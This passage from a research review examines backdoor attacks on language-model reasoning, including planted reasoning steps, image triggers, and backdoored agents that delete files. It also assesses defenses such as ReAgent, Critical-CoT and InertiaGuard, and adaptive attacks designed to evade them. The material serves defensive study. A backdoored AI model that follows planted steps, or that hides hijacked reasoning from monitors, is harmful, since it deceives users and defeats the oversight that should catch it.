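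With the same 10% allowance for false alarms, 46% to 63% of attacks still got through. Doubling the allowance lowered this only to 43–51%. The method can use 12 calls on one article, and averaged about nine on clean articles. It also relies on the backdoored model to judge its own evidence, and a quoted passage may contain the trigger itself. Liu and Zou conclude that "explanations are useful traces, not certificates", and recommend the method for deciding which cases a person should review.

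Hu and colleagues describe a related signal in their survey. Backdoored models tend to give coherent explanations for clean inputs but varied and inconsistent ones for triggered inputs, so a defender could ask for several explanations and measure how well they agree. This test would fail if the attacker had trained the model to give the same false explanation each time.

### Checks between agents and on actions

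Models that work together can check one another. *PeerGuard* (Fan and Li, 2025) had two agents answer a question using a worked example much like Chain-of-Scrutiny's, then look for contradictions between each other's reasoning and answers. In one printed exchange about what keeps the planets in orbit, both agents explained that the force was gravity and then chose option C, electrical force. Comparing their answers would not have revealed the error, because both chose the same option, but each agent noticed the contradiction between the other's reasoning and answer.

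Fan and Li tested pairs of GPT-4o and Llama3 70B agents, with one or both under attack. The agents caught 76.9% to 96.8% of triggered answers and wrongly flagged at most 8.4% of clean ones. The detailed tests used only one attack, which always forced option C. Its hidden instructions did not tell an agent to approve the other's mistakes. PeerGuard did little against AKRASIA, whose attacker plants reasoning as well as answers.

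*Your Agent Can Defend Itself against Backdoor Attacks* (Li, Liang and colleagues, 2025) extends the check from answers to actions. Its defense, *ReAgent*, is designed for agents that write a thought before each action, such as running a command. At every step, the agent's own model checks whether the action fits the thought. When the task is finished, the model uses only the thoughts to reconstruct the instruction they seem to follow, then compares it with the user's request.

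The two checks catch different attacks, and an attacker who evades one is more exposed to the other. If a backdoored agent writes that it will search a file but runs a command to delete it, its thought and action disagree. If it instead writes that it plans to delete the file, the thought and action agree, but the reconstructed instruction includes a deletion that the user never requested.

The table gives the range of results for agents based on GPT-3.5, Mistral 7B and Llama3 8B, with both kinds of backdoor.

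| Task | Planted action | Attacks that escaped detection | False alarms |
|---|---|---|---|
| File operations | Deleting text files | 24% to 47% | 3% to 6% |
| Database operations | Deleting rows | 2% to 33% | 5% to 10% |
| Online shopping | Always choosing Adidas sneakers | 10% to 48% | 12% to 24% |

*SelfCheckGPT*, an existing method that compares several responses from the same model, missed 52% to 94% of the attacks. On file operations with the more capable GPT-4o, ReAgent missed 12% of attacks and raised false alarms on 6% of clean tasks. In one test, asking the judging model to explain its verdict cut false alarms from 38% to 6% and slightly increased the number of attacks caught.

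Li, Liang and colleagues acknowledge that ReAgent struggles when the planted action fits the request. For example, buying Adidas satisfies a request for sneakers, even if an agent without the backdoor would have compared other brands. The shopping task also had the most false alarms, some caused by harmless differences in wording, such as "below $40" and "within my price range".

Timing is a bigger problem for destructive actions. ReAgent compares the instructions only after the agent has finished, so if the agent's thoughts and actions are consistent with each other when it deletes a table, ReAgent can detect the deletion only afterward. To prevent the damage, the comparison would have to run before each irreversible command, when the agent may not yet have written enough for the model to reconstruct the whole instruction.

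## Critical-CoT and belief tracking: two defenses from 2026

When a false trace leads to a matching false answer, comparing the two doesn't expose the attack. Two defenses from 2026 look for the false step instead. Critical-CoT, published in July, trains a model to notice a planted step and leave it out. InertiaGuard, published in October, tracks which answer a model favors as it reasons and flags a large change made with almost no hesitation. Both did very well in their own papers' tests, but Critical-CoT was tested only on conspicuous planted steps, and InertiaGuard works best on multiple-choice questions about images.

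### Training a model to leave out the planted step

*Critical-CoT* assumes a defender who can fine-tune the model but doesn't know whether anyone has attacked it. Truong and Le make their training examples from ordinary questions. To imitate a prompt-based attack, they take a solved question, attach a trigger, add a step the question doesn't call for, and change the answer to match. They then add a second question with the same trigger. A clean model writes the response, with a temporary instruction to look for steps that depend on an odd phrase. It points out the planted step, writes that it will ignore that step, and solves the second question normally. Truong and Le remove the instruction before training, so the defended model has to learn to make this check unprompted.

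Suppose the solved question is the one about the pens and the notebook, and its solution has an extra step that multiplies 17 dollars by 2.1. The response would say that nothing in the question justifies the multiplication, then answer the new question without that step.

A backdoor in the weights needs no demonstrations, so the model has no planted step to inspect. For this case, the only addition to the training question is a trigger phrase at a random position, and the response dismisses the phrase as irrelevant before solving the problem. Half of the training data consists of clean questions with normal responses. About 1,000 examples in total were enough, and adding more helped little.

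The training has two stages. The first is ordinary fine-tuning, which minimizes

L = L_def + λ · L_clean

where L_def is the error on the attacked examples, L_clean is the error on the clean ones and λ sets the balance between them. The second stage is direct preference optimization, the method that Zhu and colleagues used to plant BoT. For an attacked question, the preferred response ignores the planted step and the rejected one carries it out. For a clean question, the preferred response is a normal solution and the rejected one raises a false alarm.

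The next table shows what each stage contributed for GPT-OSS-20B on GSM8K, with the attack in the demonstrations.

| Training | Planted steps noticed | Correct answers under attack | Clean accuracy | False alarms |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.0% | 9.7% | 93.9% | 0.0% |
| First stage only | 92.6% | 87.9% | 76.5% | 13.4% |
| Second stage only | 24.3% | 91.7% | 92.0% | 0.3% |
| Both stages | 98.9% | 92.2% | 91.7% | 1.0% |

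The first stage alone lowered the model's clean accuracy by 17 percentage points, which Truong and Le attribute to overcaution. This suggests that false alarms can do harm, though Truong and Le argue elsewhere in the paper that they don't, because the model discards only phrases that don't affect the answer.

The second stage alone gave almost the same accuracy under attack as the full method, although the model pointed out only a quarter of the planted steps. A model can evidently learn to ignore a planted step without mentioning it. In this test, the first stage adds little for a user who only wants the right answer. It is more useful to a provider, who can use the warnings to detect that somebody has tampered with a prompt.

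### Results against demonstrations and weights

Truong and Le used BadChain for the attack through demonstrations. For the attack on the weights, they adapted BALD, an earlier method for backdooring models that control vehicles and robots, to insert a false reasoning step. Without a defense, the three models carried out the planted step on 82% to 99% of triggered questions. With Critical-CoT, they did so on less than 1%, for both attacks and all three benchmarks. The table gives the other results for GSM8K.

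| Model | Clean accuracy without and with the defense | Poisoned demonstrations: planted step noticed, correct answers | Poisoned weights: trigger noticed, correct answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-OSS-20B | 93.9%, 91.7% | 98.9%, 92.2% | 96.9%, 72.4% |
| Llama-2 13B | 43.4%, 42.2% | 97.9%, 41.8% | 79.0%, 38.2% |
| Qwen3-14B | 97.5%, 96.8% | 99.4%, 95.9% | 99.3%, 91.7% |

The low score of 72.4% comes from the attack rather than the defense. Planting the backdoor had already cut GPT-OSS-20B's accuracy on clean questions from 93.9% to 74.4%. This makes the test less demanding than it looks, because an attacker would struggle to get anyone to adopt a model that had lost a fifth of its accuracy on school arithmetic.

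Llama-2 failed to name the trigger in 21% of cases but carried out the planted step in only 0.3%. So the training seems to have weakened the backdoor directly, whether or not the model named the trigger. Ordinary fine-tuning on clean data might have had some of the same effect. Truong and Le compared their method with clean fine-tuning, but apparently only on poisoned demonstrations, where the weights contain no backdoor to remove.

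One printed example of a successful defense ends with a wrong answer. The question is "I did not need a servant. I was not a what?", and the planted rule moves the answer to the next letter. The model points out the rule, writes that it will solve the question properly, and chooses C, hired help. The sensible answer is B, rich person, so the model has given the answer the attacker wanted. This is probably a coincidence, because the model misreads the question in its reasoning trace and never shifts a letter. But a user who had read the warning would have had little reason to doubt the answer.

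### New triggers, new tasks and earlier defenses

Truong and Le say that the triggers in their main tests did not appear in the defensive training. However, their examples of training triggers include an emoticon and an archaic phrase that were also used in those tests. If the training data contained them, the main results don't show that the defense works on new triggers. A separate test used a more natural phrase that is not among the printed training examples. GPT-OSS-20B named this phrase 97.5% of the time and carried out the planted step in 0.45% of cases.

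The defense also transferred between tasks. Models trained on arithmetic detected more than 92% of the planted steps in commonsense questions, and models trained on commonsense questions detected about 90% or more of those in arithmetic. The planted steps multiply a number in arithmetic and change a letter in commonsense questions, but in the printed examples both kinds mention the trigger or repeat it. The paper doesn't test a planted step that lacks this sign and fits the subject of the question, such as a sales tax added to the price of the pens.

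The model might also reject a genuine rule. For example, a shop might use demonstrations to teach a model to add its delivery charge to every order, and that step would also look unjustified by the question. The false-alarm rate of about 1% comes from ordinary benchmark questions, which contain no such rules.

In the comparison with earlier defenses, GPT-OSS-20B carried out BadChain's planted step on 86.7% of triggered GSM8K questions with no defense and 90.1% after clean fine-tuning. ONION and Chain-of-Scrutiny each reduced the rate only to about 64%, while Critical-CoT reduced it to 0.4%. In one published example where Chain-of-Scrutiny failed, the model's output described the planted rule as "arbitrary" but identified no contradiction, because the solution applied the rule consistently. Shuffle++ also stopped most attacks, but accuracy on clean MATH questions was only 20.6%, compared with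 89.3% for Critical-CoT. The comparison omits the closest earlier method, *Thought Purity* (2025), which uses reinforcement learning.

Truong and Le also tried putting the warning in the model's system prompt, without any training. In one example they print, the model still followed a backdoor in its weights. In another, Llama-2 mistook the words "For Christmas" in a clean problem about toys for a trigger. An attacker who controls the prompt could also interfere with the warning, so the trained version is more realistic. However, the trained version requires the ability to fine-tune the model, which most customers of commercial models don't have.

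Truong and Le report no test against an attacker who knows about the defense. They also did not test triggers based on a topic or meaning, and say that existing reasoning backdoors mostly use explicit triggers. But some of the most practical attacks do not. DarkMind can respond to an addition step in the model's own reasoning, and the poisoned models in *Thought-Transfer* respond to a subject such as online privacy. In both cases, the question contains no abnormal phrase for the model to reject.

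### Backdoors with a trigger in the image

A multimodal model accepts images as well as text, so an attacker can put the trigger in a picture, as a small logo, a faint pattern over the whole image or a change too slight to see. *BadToken* (2025) introduced the first backdoor that substitutes or adds individual words in such a model's output. The model's reasoning may then support a different answer from the one it outputs, and a consistency check can catch this mismatch.

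*ReShift* (Dou, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) trains models to change direction within the reasoning trace. A triggered model reasons toward the right answer, writes a phrase such as "Wait, let me think", and then gives a reason to prefer the attacker's answer. Reasoning models use the same kind of phrase when they correct real mistakes, so the phrase alone doesn't show that a model has a backdoor. The training combines imitation of poisoned traces with reinforcement learning that rewards the attacker's answer, the reflective phrase, and a rise in the model's uncertainty when it changes direction.

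In one printed example, the model is asked what best describes a pool of water in a photograph. The clean model's trace describes the water as clear, and its answer is "fresh". The attacked model's trace first calls "fresh" plausible, then, after a pause, describes the water as murky on a closer look, and the answer is "dirty". The trace and the answer agree, but anyone who could see the photograph would know that the observation was false.

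Dou and colleagues tested two open models, Qwen2.5-VL-7B and InternVL3.5-8B. On the two benchmarks that supplied the training data, the models gave the attacker's answer to 97% to 100% of triggered questions, and their accuracy on questions without the trigger stayed within two percentage points of the original. On two benchmarks not used in training, the attack on the Qwen model succeeded 74% and 79% of the time.

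They also report that two earlier detectors were only 9% to 17% accurate against ReShift, which they describe as close to random guessing. But guessing would be right half the time on an equal mix of clean and triggered images. The test apparently used 100 triggered images, so the figures are probably the share of those images that the detectors flagged. That share is hard to interpret without knowing how many clean images they also flagged.

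### Entropy and belief inertia

Entropy measures how uncertain a model is about its next token. At position t it is

H_t = −Σ p_t(v) log p_t(v)

where the sum runs over every possible token v, and p_t(v) is the probability that the model gives it. With natural logarithms, the unit is the nat. Entropy is 0 when the model is certain and 0.69 when it is split equally between two tokens.

Most tokens in a trace have an entropy close to 0. *Beyond the 80/20 Rule* (2025) calls the few uncertain ones "forking tokens", because they often lead to different lines of reasoning. *Mitigating Overthinking in Large Reasoning Language Models via Reasoning Path Deviation Monitoring* (2026) found that they are mainly transition words. An honest change of mind should therefore include some uncertain tokens, where the model could have continued differently.

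InertiaGuard, the detector that Zhang and colleagues present in *Detecting Chain-of-Thought Hijacking in Backdoored Multimodal Large Reasoning Models*, compares this uncertainty with the change in the model's preferred answer. After each sentence of the trace, it asks the model for a final answer and reads the probability of each option. If p_i and p_j are these probabilities before and after a passage, the belief inertia of the passage is

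BI(i, j) = H_ij − D(p_j ‖ p_i)

H_ij is the total entropy of the tokens in the passage. D is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a standard measure of how far one set of probabilities has moved from another:

D(p_j ‖ p_i) = Σ p_j(o) log [p_j(o) / p_i(o)]

with the sum over the answer options o. Belief inertia is low when a passage changes the answer a great deal but contains little uncertainty.

Take the pool of water, with three possible answers and made-up probabilities:

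| Answer | Before the passage | After the passage |
|---|---|---|
| Fresh | 90% | 5% |
| Dirty | 5% | 90% |
| Frozen | 5% | 5% |

The change in belief is 0.90 × log(0.90/0.05) + 0.05 × log(0.05/0.90) + 0.05 × log(1), or about 2.46 nats. If the passage has 20 tokens and the model gives each one a probability of 99.7%, each token has an entropy of about 0.02, for a total of 0.4. The belief inertia is then 0.4 − 2.46, or about −2.1.

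These numbers are inconsistent. Before the passage, the model had about a 94% chance of writing exactly those 20 tokens (0.997^20 ≈ 0.94), and after them it gave "dirty" a probability of 90%. If the model's early answers had accounted for what it was about to write, it would have given "dirty" a probability of at least 0.94 × 0.90, or about 85%, before the passage, but it gave 5%.

Now suppose the model makes the same change through genuine reasoning, and at six of the 20 tokens it gives two continuations a probability of one half each. The total entropy rises to about 4.4 and the belief inertia to about 2.0. The model could have written many other passages, so it makes sense that it gave "dirty" a low probability beforehand.

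Zhang and colleagues prove the general rule. If s is the passage and q(s) its probability, a model with consistent beliefs must satisfy

p_i(o) ≥ q(s) · p_j(o)

for every answer o. It follows that D can't exceed −log q(s). If the model always writes the likeliest token, −log q(s) can't exceed the total entropy, so belief inertia can't be negative. Real models don't meet these conditions exactly. The detector therefore has no fixed cutoff at zero and takes its threshold from clean traces of the same model.

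Honest passages can also have low inertia, for example when a model does simple arithmetic with numbers it has already read from a chart. To reduce false alarms, the detector checks only passages with a token that depends strongly on the image. It finds these tokens by replacing the image with a black frame and measuring how much the next-token probabilities change. It then searches every run of consecutive sentences, because the turn and the new answer may fall in different sentences. The trace's score is the lowest inertia it finds.

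The two papers disagree about how entropy changes at a ReShift turn. Dou and colleagues report a sharp rise, but Zhang and colleagues found that entropy fell at hijacked turns and rose at honest ones. A detector that flagged sudden rises caught only 3% of hijacks by the full ReShift attack on one benchmark and 47% on another. Zhang and colleagues had to build their own version of the attack, which succeeded less often than the original, so it may not have reproduced the original turn exactly.

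### Detection and false alarms

Zhang and colleagues tested the detector on Qwen2.5-VL-7B against four attacks: BadToken, two versions of ReShift, and ReWire, which dismisses the correct answer with a statement about procedure. They used 200 multiple-choice questions from each of four benchmarks. A-OKVQA asks about photographs and ScienceQA about school science, and both supplied training data for the attacks. MathVista has math problems with images, and MMMU has university-level questions.

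The table gives the share of successful hijacks that each method caught, averaged over the four attacks, with a threshold meant to flag 5% of clean traces.

| Benchmark | InertiaGuard | GLM-4.5V, reading the trace and seeing the image | GPT-OSS-120B, reading the trace only | Entropy of the first token |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A-OKVQA | 99.1% | 95.1% | 59.7% | 41.2% |
| ScienceQA | 95.5% | 86.0% | 53.1% | 44.6% |
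| MathVista | 90.5% | 26.8% | 6.6% | 51.0% |
| MMMU | 88.5% | 43.8% | 12.6% | 43.1% |

A monitor that sees the image does nearly as well as InertiaGuard on ordinary photographs, where it can check a claim, such as one about murky water, against the picture. It does much worse than InertiaGuard on mathematical and university-level questions, probably because it would have to solve the problem to recognize the false step. InertiaGuard doesn't need the right answer. First-token entropy detects ReShift well but catches at most 11% of hijacks by the other two attacks, so a defender who tested it only against ReShift would overrate it.

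If one image in a thousand contained a trigger, a 5% false-alarm rate would produce about 50 false alarms for each real attack. The detector is therefore better suited to choosing traces for a second check than to blocking answers automatically.

The defender needs the model's output probabilities, the ability to rerun the model with a changed image and prompt, and 50 clean traces from the same model and task. The defender doesn't need poisoned examples or to know the trigger. These requirements suit a company that runs a downloaded model on its own computers. The check added 0.8 seconds to an average response time of 4.9 seconds and required no second model. Using GLM-4.5V instead took only 0.14 seconds but occupied four extra processors.

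On A-OKVQA, the detector caught about 99% of hijacks by the simpler version of ReShift, whether the trigger was a logo, a pattern blended into the whole image or an invisible change. It also caught 99% when the attacked model was a 32-billion-parameter Qwen model, the largest in the study. The rate was lowest, at 90.7%, for Qwen3-VL-8B-Thinking, a newer model with a built-in thinking mode.

The entropy term contributes less than one would expect from the theory. When Zhang and colleagues removed it and scored only the change in belief, the share of hijacks caught fell from 97.2% to 92.7% on the two familiar benchmarks and from 89.5% to 75.2% on the two unfamiliar ones. Large changes of answer are apparently rare enough in this model's clean traces to be suspicious by themselves. Entropy should matter more for models that often revise their answers.

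Removing the image check had a smaller effect, leaving detection rates of 94.1% and 78.9%. The same measure might therefore work on text-only backdoors such as BadChain, but Zhang and colleagues did not test this. Arithmetic problems would need a different way to read the model's beliefs, because they have no fixed list of options. For open-ended questions about images, the detector collects candidate answers from the trace. It still separated most hijacked traces from clean ones, but it caught fewer at low false-alarm rates.

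Zhang and colleagues tested attackers who know how the detector works. They designed five attacks to evade it, and these still hijacked the model on 80% to 98.5% of triggered questions. The detector caught 96% to 97% of the hijacks from two attacks, 87% and 91% from two others, and 78% from the strongest. All five tests used Qwen2.5-VL-7B and A-OKVQA, the benchmark on which the detector does best, so an informed attacker might escape detection more often on harder questions.

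## Are stronger reasoners easier to backdoor?

BadChain teaches a model a false step through worked examples, and Xiang and colleagues concluded from it that models with stronger reasoning are more susceptible. If that is true in general, each improvement in reasoning also helps attackers. Guo and colleagues cite the finding as a reason for designing DarkMind, while Hu and colleagues say only that stronger reasoning "may" make models more susceptible. The evidence supports only the narrower claim that better models are often better at picking up a planted rule from a prompt, and much better at carrying it out correctly. The results for attacks through training conflict.

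### Four models and a vote

Xiang and colleagues averaged BadChain's success rate over six benchmarks, two triggers, and prompting with and without self-consistency. The table shows these averages alongside each model's accuracy without an attack, averaged over the same benchmarks and prompting methods.

| Model | Accuracy without an attack | Planted step took effect |
|---|---|---|
| Llama2 | 57.9% | 76.6% |
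| PaLM2 | 66.4% | 87.1% |
| GPT-3.5 | 76.1% | 85.1% |
| GPT-4 | 88.4% | 97.0% |

GPT-4 is highest in both accuracy and susceptibility, and Llama2 is lowest in both. But GPT-3.5 is almost ten percentage points more accurate than PaLM2 and slightly less susceptible. With only four models, the two rankings would match this closely, with at most one neighboring pair swapped, one time in six even if accuracy and susceptibility were unrelated.

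Llama2's low average is largely due to Letter, the letter-joining task, where the planted step took effect only 36% to 40% of the time. Without that task, Llama2 averages 83.7% and GPT-3.5 averages 83.8%, even though GPT-3.5 solved about 15 percentage points more of the questions. On MATH with the punctuation trigger and standard prompting, the planted step took effect 82.4% of the time for both Llama2 and GPT-4, even though GPT-4 solved more than twice as many problems.

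Xiang and colleagues also point to self-consistency, a vote over ten reasoning chains that they say makes better use of a model's reasoning. By their count, it left the attack's success rate the same or higher in 41 of 48 combinations of model, task and trigger. This shows that voting is a poor defense, but it is weak evidence about reasoning skill. All ten chains follow the same poisoned demonstrations, so the vote amplifies whatever the model does most often. If each chain independently had an 80% chance of containing the planted step, the attacker would win the vote about 98% of the time, compared with about 27% if the chance were 40%. Most of the exceptions in the printed results involve Llama2, including the Letter task, where the attack's success rate was already below half and fell from 40% to 37%.

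### Following the rule and carrying it out

In BadChain's arithmetic tests, the attacker's answer is the correct result times 2.1, so the model has to find the correct result first. A weak model can follow the planted rule faithfully, get the original sum wrong, and count as a failure on the stricter measure. If following the rule and solving the problem are independent, then

P(target answer) = P(planted step) × P(correct solution)

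For GPT-4 on GSM8K, the formula predicts about 88% (97.0% × 91.2%), and Xiang and colleagues observed 89.0%. It also works fairly well for the other three models. These results all use the punctuation trigger and standard prompting.

| Model | Planted step | Accuracy without an attack | Predicted target answers | Observed target answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama2 | 65.7% | 49.6% | 32.6% | 32.8% |
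| PaLM2 | 89.1% | 59.3% | 52.8% | 48.9% |
| GPT-3.5 | 79.2% | 72.2% | 57.2% | 60.1% |
| GPT-4 | 97.0% | 91.2% | 88.5% | 89.0% |

GPT-4 gave the attacker's exact answer 2.7 times as often as Llama2. This ratio is the product of a factor of about 1.8 from solving more of the problems and a factor of about 1.5 from taking the planted step more often. The larger part of the gap therefore comes from GPT-4's skill at school arithmetic, which does not depend on the attack.

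The formula fails for Llama2 on MATH, where it predicts 28% but the observed rate was 5.0%. Llama2's accuracy on clean questions also dropped under this attack, from 33.6% to 19.3%, but the formula still predicts 16% when given the lower accuracy. The planted multiplication may have been too hard for Llama2 when the answer was a fraction or an expression.

DarkMind, whose cues appear only in the model's own reasoning, produced a wider gap. Its success rate after activation averaged 26.0% for GPT-3.5 and 72.0% for o1 on commonsense questions, and 15.4% and 99.3% on the letter task. Guo and colleagues infer a link between a model's capability and its vulnerability. But GPT-3.5 recognized the cue nearly as well as o1 did, with average scores of 88.6% and 94.2% on the commonsense questions and 81.5% and 100% on the letter task. It mostly failed to produce the attacker's answer. Without an attack,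 GPT-3.5 joined the letters correctly only 46.4% of the time, and the hidden rule then required it to reverse them. On true-or-false questions, where the attacker wants the wrong answer, GPT-3.5 gave it 35.4% of the time after activation, compared with 25.0% without an attack.

The operand trigger, which changes a number whenever the model adds, is better evidence for the original claim, because the recognition score doesn't depend on reaching a particular answer. On GSM8K, the recognition score was 62.5% for GPT-3.5, 96.0% for GPT-4o and 98.6% for o1. Guo and colleagues explain that the model has to notice the addition and then find the right number to change, which gives a weaker model more chances to make a mistake. But Llama3 recognized the trigger more reliably than GPT-3.5, at 72.3%, even though it solved fewer GSM8K problems without an attack (65.3% compared with 73.5%).

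### Sizes within one family

GPT-4 and Llama2 differ in size, training data and developer, so comparing them can't isolate the effect of reasoning ability. Two benchmarks, *BackdoorLLM* and *ELBA-Bench* (2025), reran BadChain on several sizes of the same model. The table averages *BackdoorLLM*'s results over six tasks and *ELBA-Bench*'s over five. *ELBA-Bench* also covers two OpenAI models.

| Benchmark | Model | Accuracy without an attack | Planted step | Exact target answer |
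|---|---|---|---|---|
| BackdoorLLM | Llama-2 7B | 39% | 42% | 13% |
| BackdoorLLM | Llama-2 13B | 42% | 50% | 22% |
| BackdoorLLM | Llama-2 70B | 54% | 42% | 21% |
| BackdoorLLM | Llama-3 8B | 53% | 56% | 29% |
| BackdoorLLM | Llama-3 70B | 75% | 63% | 50% |
| ELBA-Bench | Vicuna 7B | 41% | 35% | 15% |
| ELBA-Bench | Vicuna 13B | 42% | 47% | 18% |
| ELBA-Bench | Vicuna 33B | 49% | 53% | 25% |
| ELBA-Bench | GPT-3.5 | 63% | 51% | 35% |
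| ELBA-Bench | GPT-4o | 71% | 73% | 62% |

Larger models in a family did not always have higher attack success rates in *BackdoorLLM*'s results, although the paper concludes that they "consistently" do. In the Llama-2 family, the 70-billion-parameter model took the planted step no more often on average than the 7-billion one, although it solved about 16 percentage points more of the questions. In the Llama-3 family, the average rate rose from 8 to 70 billion parameters, but while the rate on CSQA rose from 68.6% to 98.9%, the rate on Letter fell from 52.9% to 22.7%. The Vicuna results fit the conclusion better, because the rate rose with each increase in size.

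*ELBA-Bench* also concludes that stronger reasoning goes with lower robustness, and cites Llama-3 8B among its examples. On GSM8K, that model solved 71.0% of problems without an attack and took the planted step on 99.2% of triggered ones. GPT-4o solved 72.5% and took the step on only 80.2%. GPT-4o's accuracy is probably understated, because it gave the exact target answer on 73.3% of triggered problems, or about nine in ten of those where it took the step, and it could hardly do that without solving nearly all of them. If so, GPT-4o is a far better reasoner than Llama-3 8B but is less susceptible to the attack.

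Another weakness of the GSM8K tests in *ELBA-Bench* is that every demonstration was poisoned. Accuracy on clean questions fell to 4.6% for both OpenAI models. A model that takes the planted step with or without the trigger is copying its examples, which is easier than learning to take the step only when the trigger appears.

### Attacks through training

An attack through the prompt depends on the model inferring a rule from a few examples or following a written one. Xiang and colleagues cite earlier findings that small models tend to copy only the format of their demonstrations, while larger ones can learn from examples that contradict what they already know. The attacker benefits from this ability to learn from the prompt rather than from reasoning itself, though the two usually improve together.

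A poor reasoner can learn a backdoor through training, which changes the weights over many examples. Parekh's attack had a 100% success rate, excluding ordinary errors, on a model that solved only 34% of GSM8K problems. BadThink, by Liu and colleagues, succeeded in nearly every test on four sizes of DeepSeek-R1, from 1.5 to 32 billion parameters. Because success was almost total at every size, we can't tell from these tests whether one size is easier to backdoor than another.

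*Thought-Transfer* has the clearest evidence that larger models are more susceptible to poisoned training. It trained Qwen2.5 models with 1.5, 3, 7 and 14 billion parameters on the same dataset, and the attack succeeded more often as model size increased. In separate tests of further training, the attack's success rate started at 60% for the 3-billion-parameter model and 81% for the 14-billion-parameter one. The target behavior, recommending a product, requires no mathematics, so the problem with BadChain's target answers doesn't arise.

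But *Thought-Transfer* also reports that this dataset lowered the benchmark scores of the two smaller models and raised those of the two larger ones. The smaller models seem to have learned less from all of the data, including the poison. During training, attack success rose along with benchmark scores and leveled off around the third or fourth pass through the data. The result probably reflects how much a model learns from a fixed amount of training more than how well it reasons.

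Studies of poisoning that doesn't target reasoning also have mixed results. *Scaling Trends for Data Poisoning in LLMs* (2024) found that larger models learn harmful behavior from poisoned data faster on average, but that Google's Gemma-2 family probably shows the reverse. *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples* (2025) suggests that an attacker doesn't need many more poisoned examples as the training set grows, which removes one reason to expect large models to be safer.

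Inserting a backdoor by editing a model's weights directly seems to be harder in larger models. *BackdoorLLM* tested one such attack, BadEdit, on classifying the tone of sentences. Without worked examples in the prompt, the attack succeeded on 99.5% of triggered inputs for a GPT-2 model with 1.5 billion parameters, 88.6% for Llama-2 7B and 60.7% for Llama-3 8B. For Llama-3, the rate was 48.1% even without the trigger, so the trigger made little difference. *BackdoorLLM* attributes the decline to redundancy in larger models, which makes it harder to find the few weights that would carry the backdoor. The models also differ in age and training, so size may not fully explain the decline.

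### Whether more reasoning protects a model

A strong reasoner might notice a false step and discard it. The main evidence is from *Reasoning Introduces New Poisoning Attacks Yet Makes Them More Complicated*, where most diverted traces did not change the answer. However, the model rarely corrected itself openly, and the clean answers in its training data may explain much of the result. The experiment also used only one model size, and the researchers note that self-correction could vary with size or capability.

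*How Well Can Reasoning Models Identify and Recover from Unhelpful Thoughts?* (2025) inserted short, irrelevant thoughts into models' reasoning and found that larger models recovered no better than smaller ones, and sometimes worse. This was not a backdoor test, since nobody had trained the models to produce those thoughts, but it weakens the expectation that self-correction improves automatically with scale.

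Changing how much a single model can think is a cleaner comparison because its weights stay the same. In *Thought-Transfer*, a higher limit on thinking tokens raised scores on all three benchmarks but did not lastingly reduce either the planted advertisement or the false chemistry concept. In *Backdoors in RLVR* (2026), a backdoored 1.5-billion-parameter reasoning model learned to put harmful content at the end of a long chain instead of using its reasoning to resist the trigger. Neither result is evidence that a larger thinking budget is a dependable defense.

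### An experiment that would settle it

No published study appears to have compared models while holding constant both the attack and how hard the questions are for each model. A good test would compare several sizes from one family, such as the four DeepSeek-R1 models that Liu and colleagues used. It would also compare models of the same size with and without reasoning training, because larger models differ from smaller ones in much more than reasoning.

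For the attack through the prompt, the researchers would give every model the same poisoned demonstrations. They would use only questions that all the models solve reliably without a trigger, and would first check that each model can carry out the planted operation when asked openly. A model that then failed to give the attacker's answer would have failed to follow the rule, since poor arithmetic would be an unlikely explanation. The researchers would record how often the planted step appears with and without the trigger, and how often the exact target answer follows.

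They would also need a harmless control, such as demonstrations that teach the model to convert dollars to euros when a certain phrase appears. If the models that learn this rule best also take the planted step most often, and reasoning skill predicts nothing further among models that learn the rule equally well, then skill at following examples makes them susceptible.

For the attack through training, the researchers would train each model on the same poisoned examples, in several amounts small enough to keep the success rate well below 100%. They would then repeat both attacks with different limits on thinking tokens. An 80% chance of detecting the difference between success rates of 90% and 95% requires about 430 questions per model, more than BadChain used to test Llama2 on any task.
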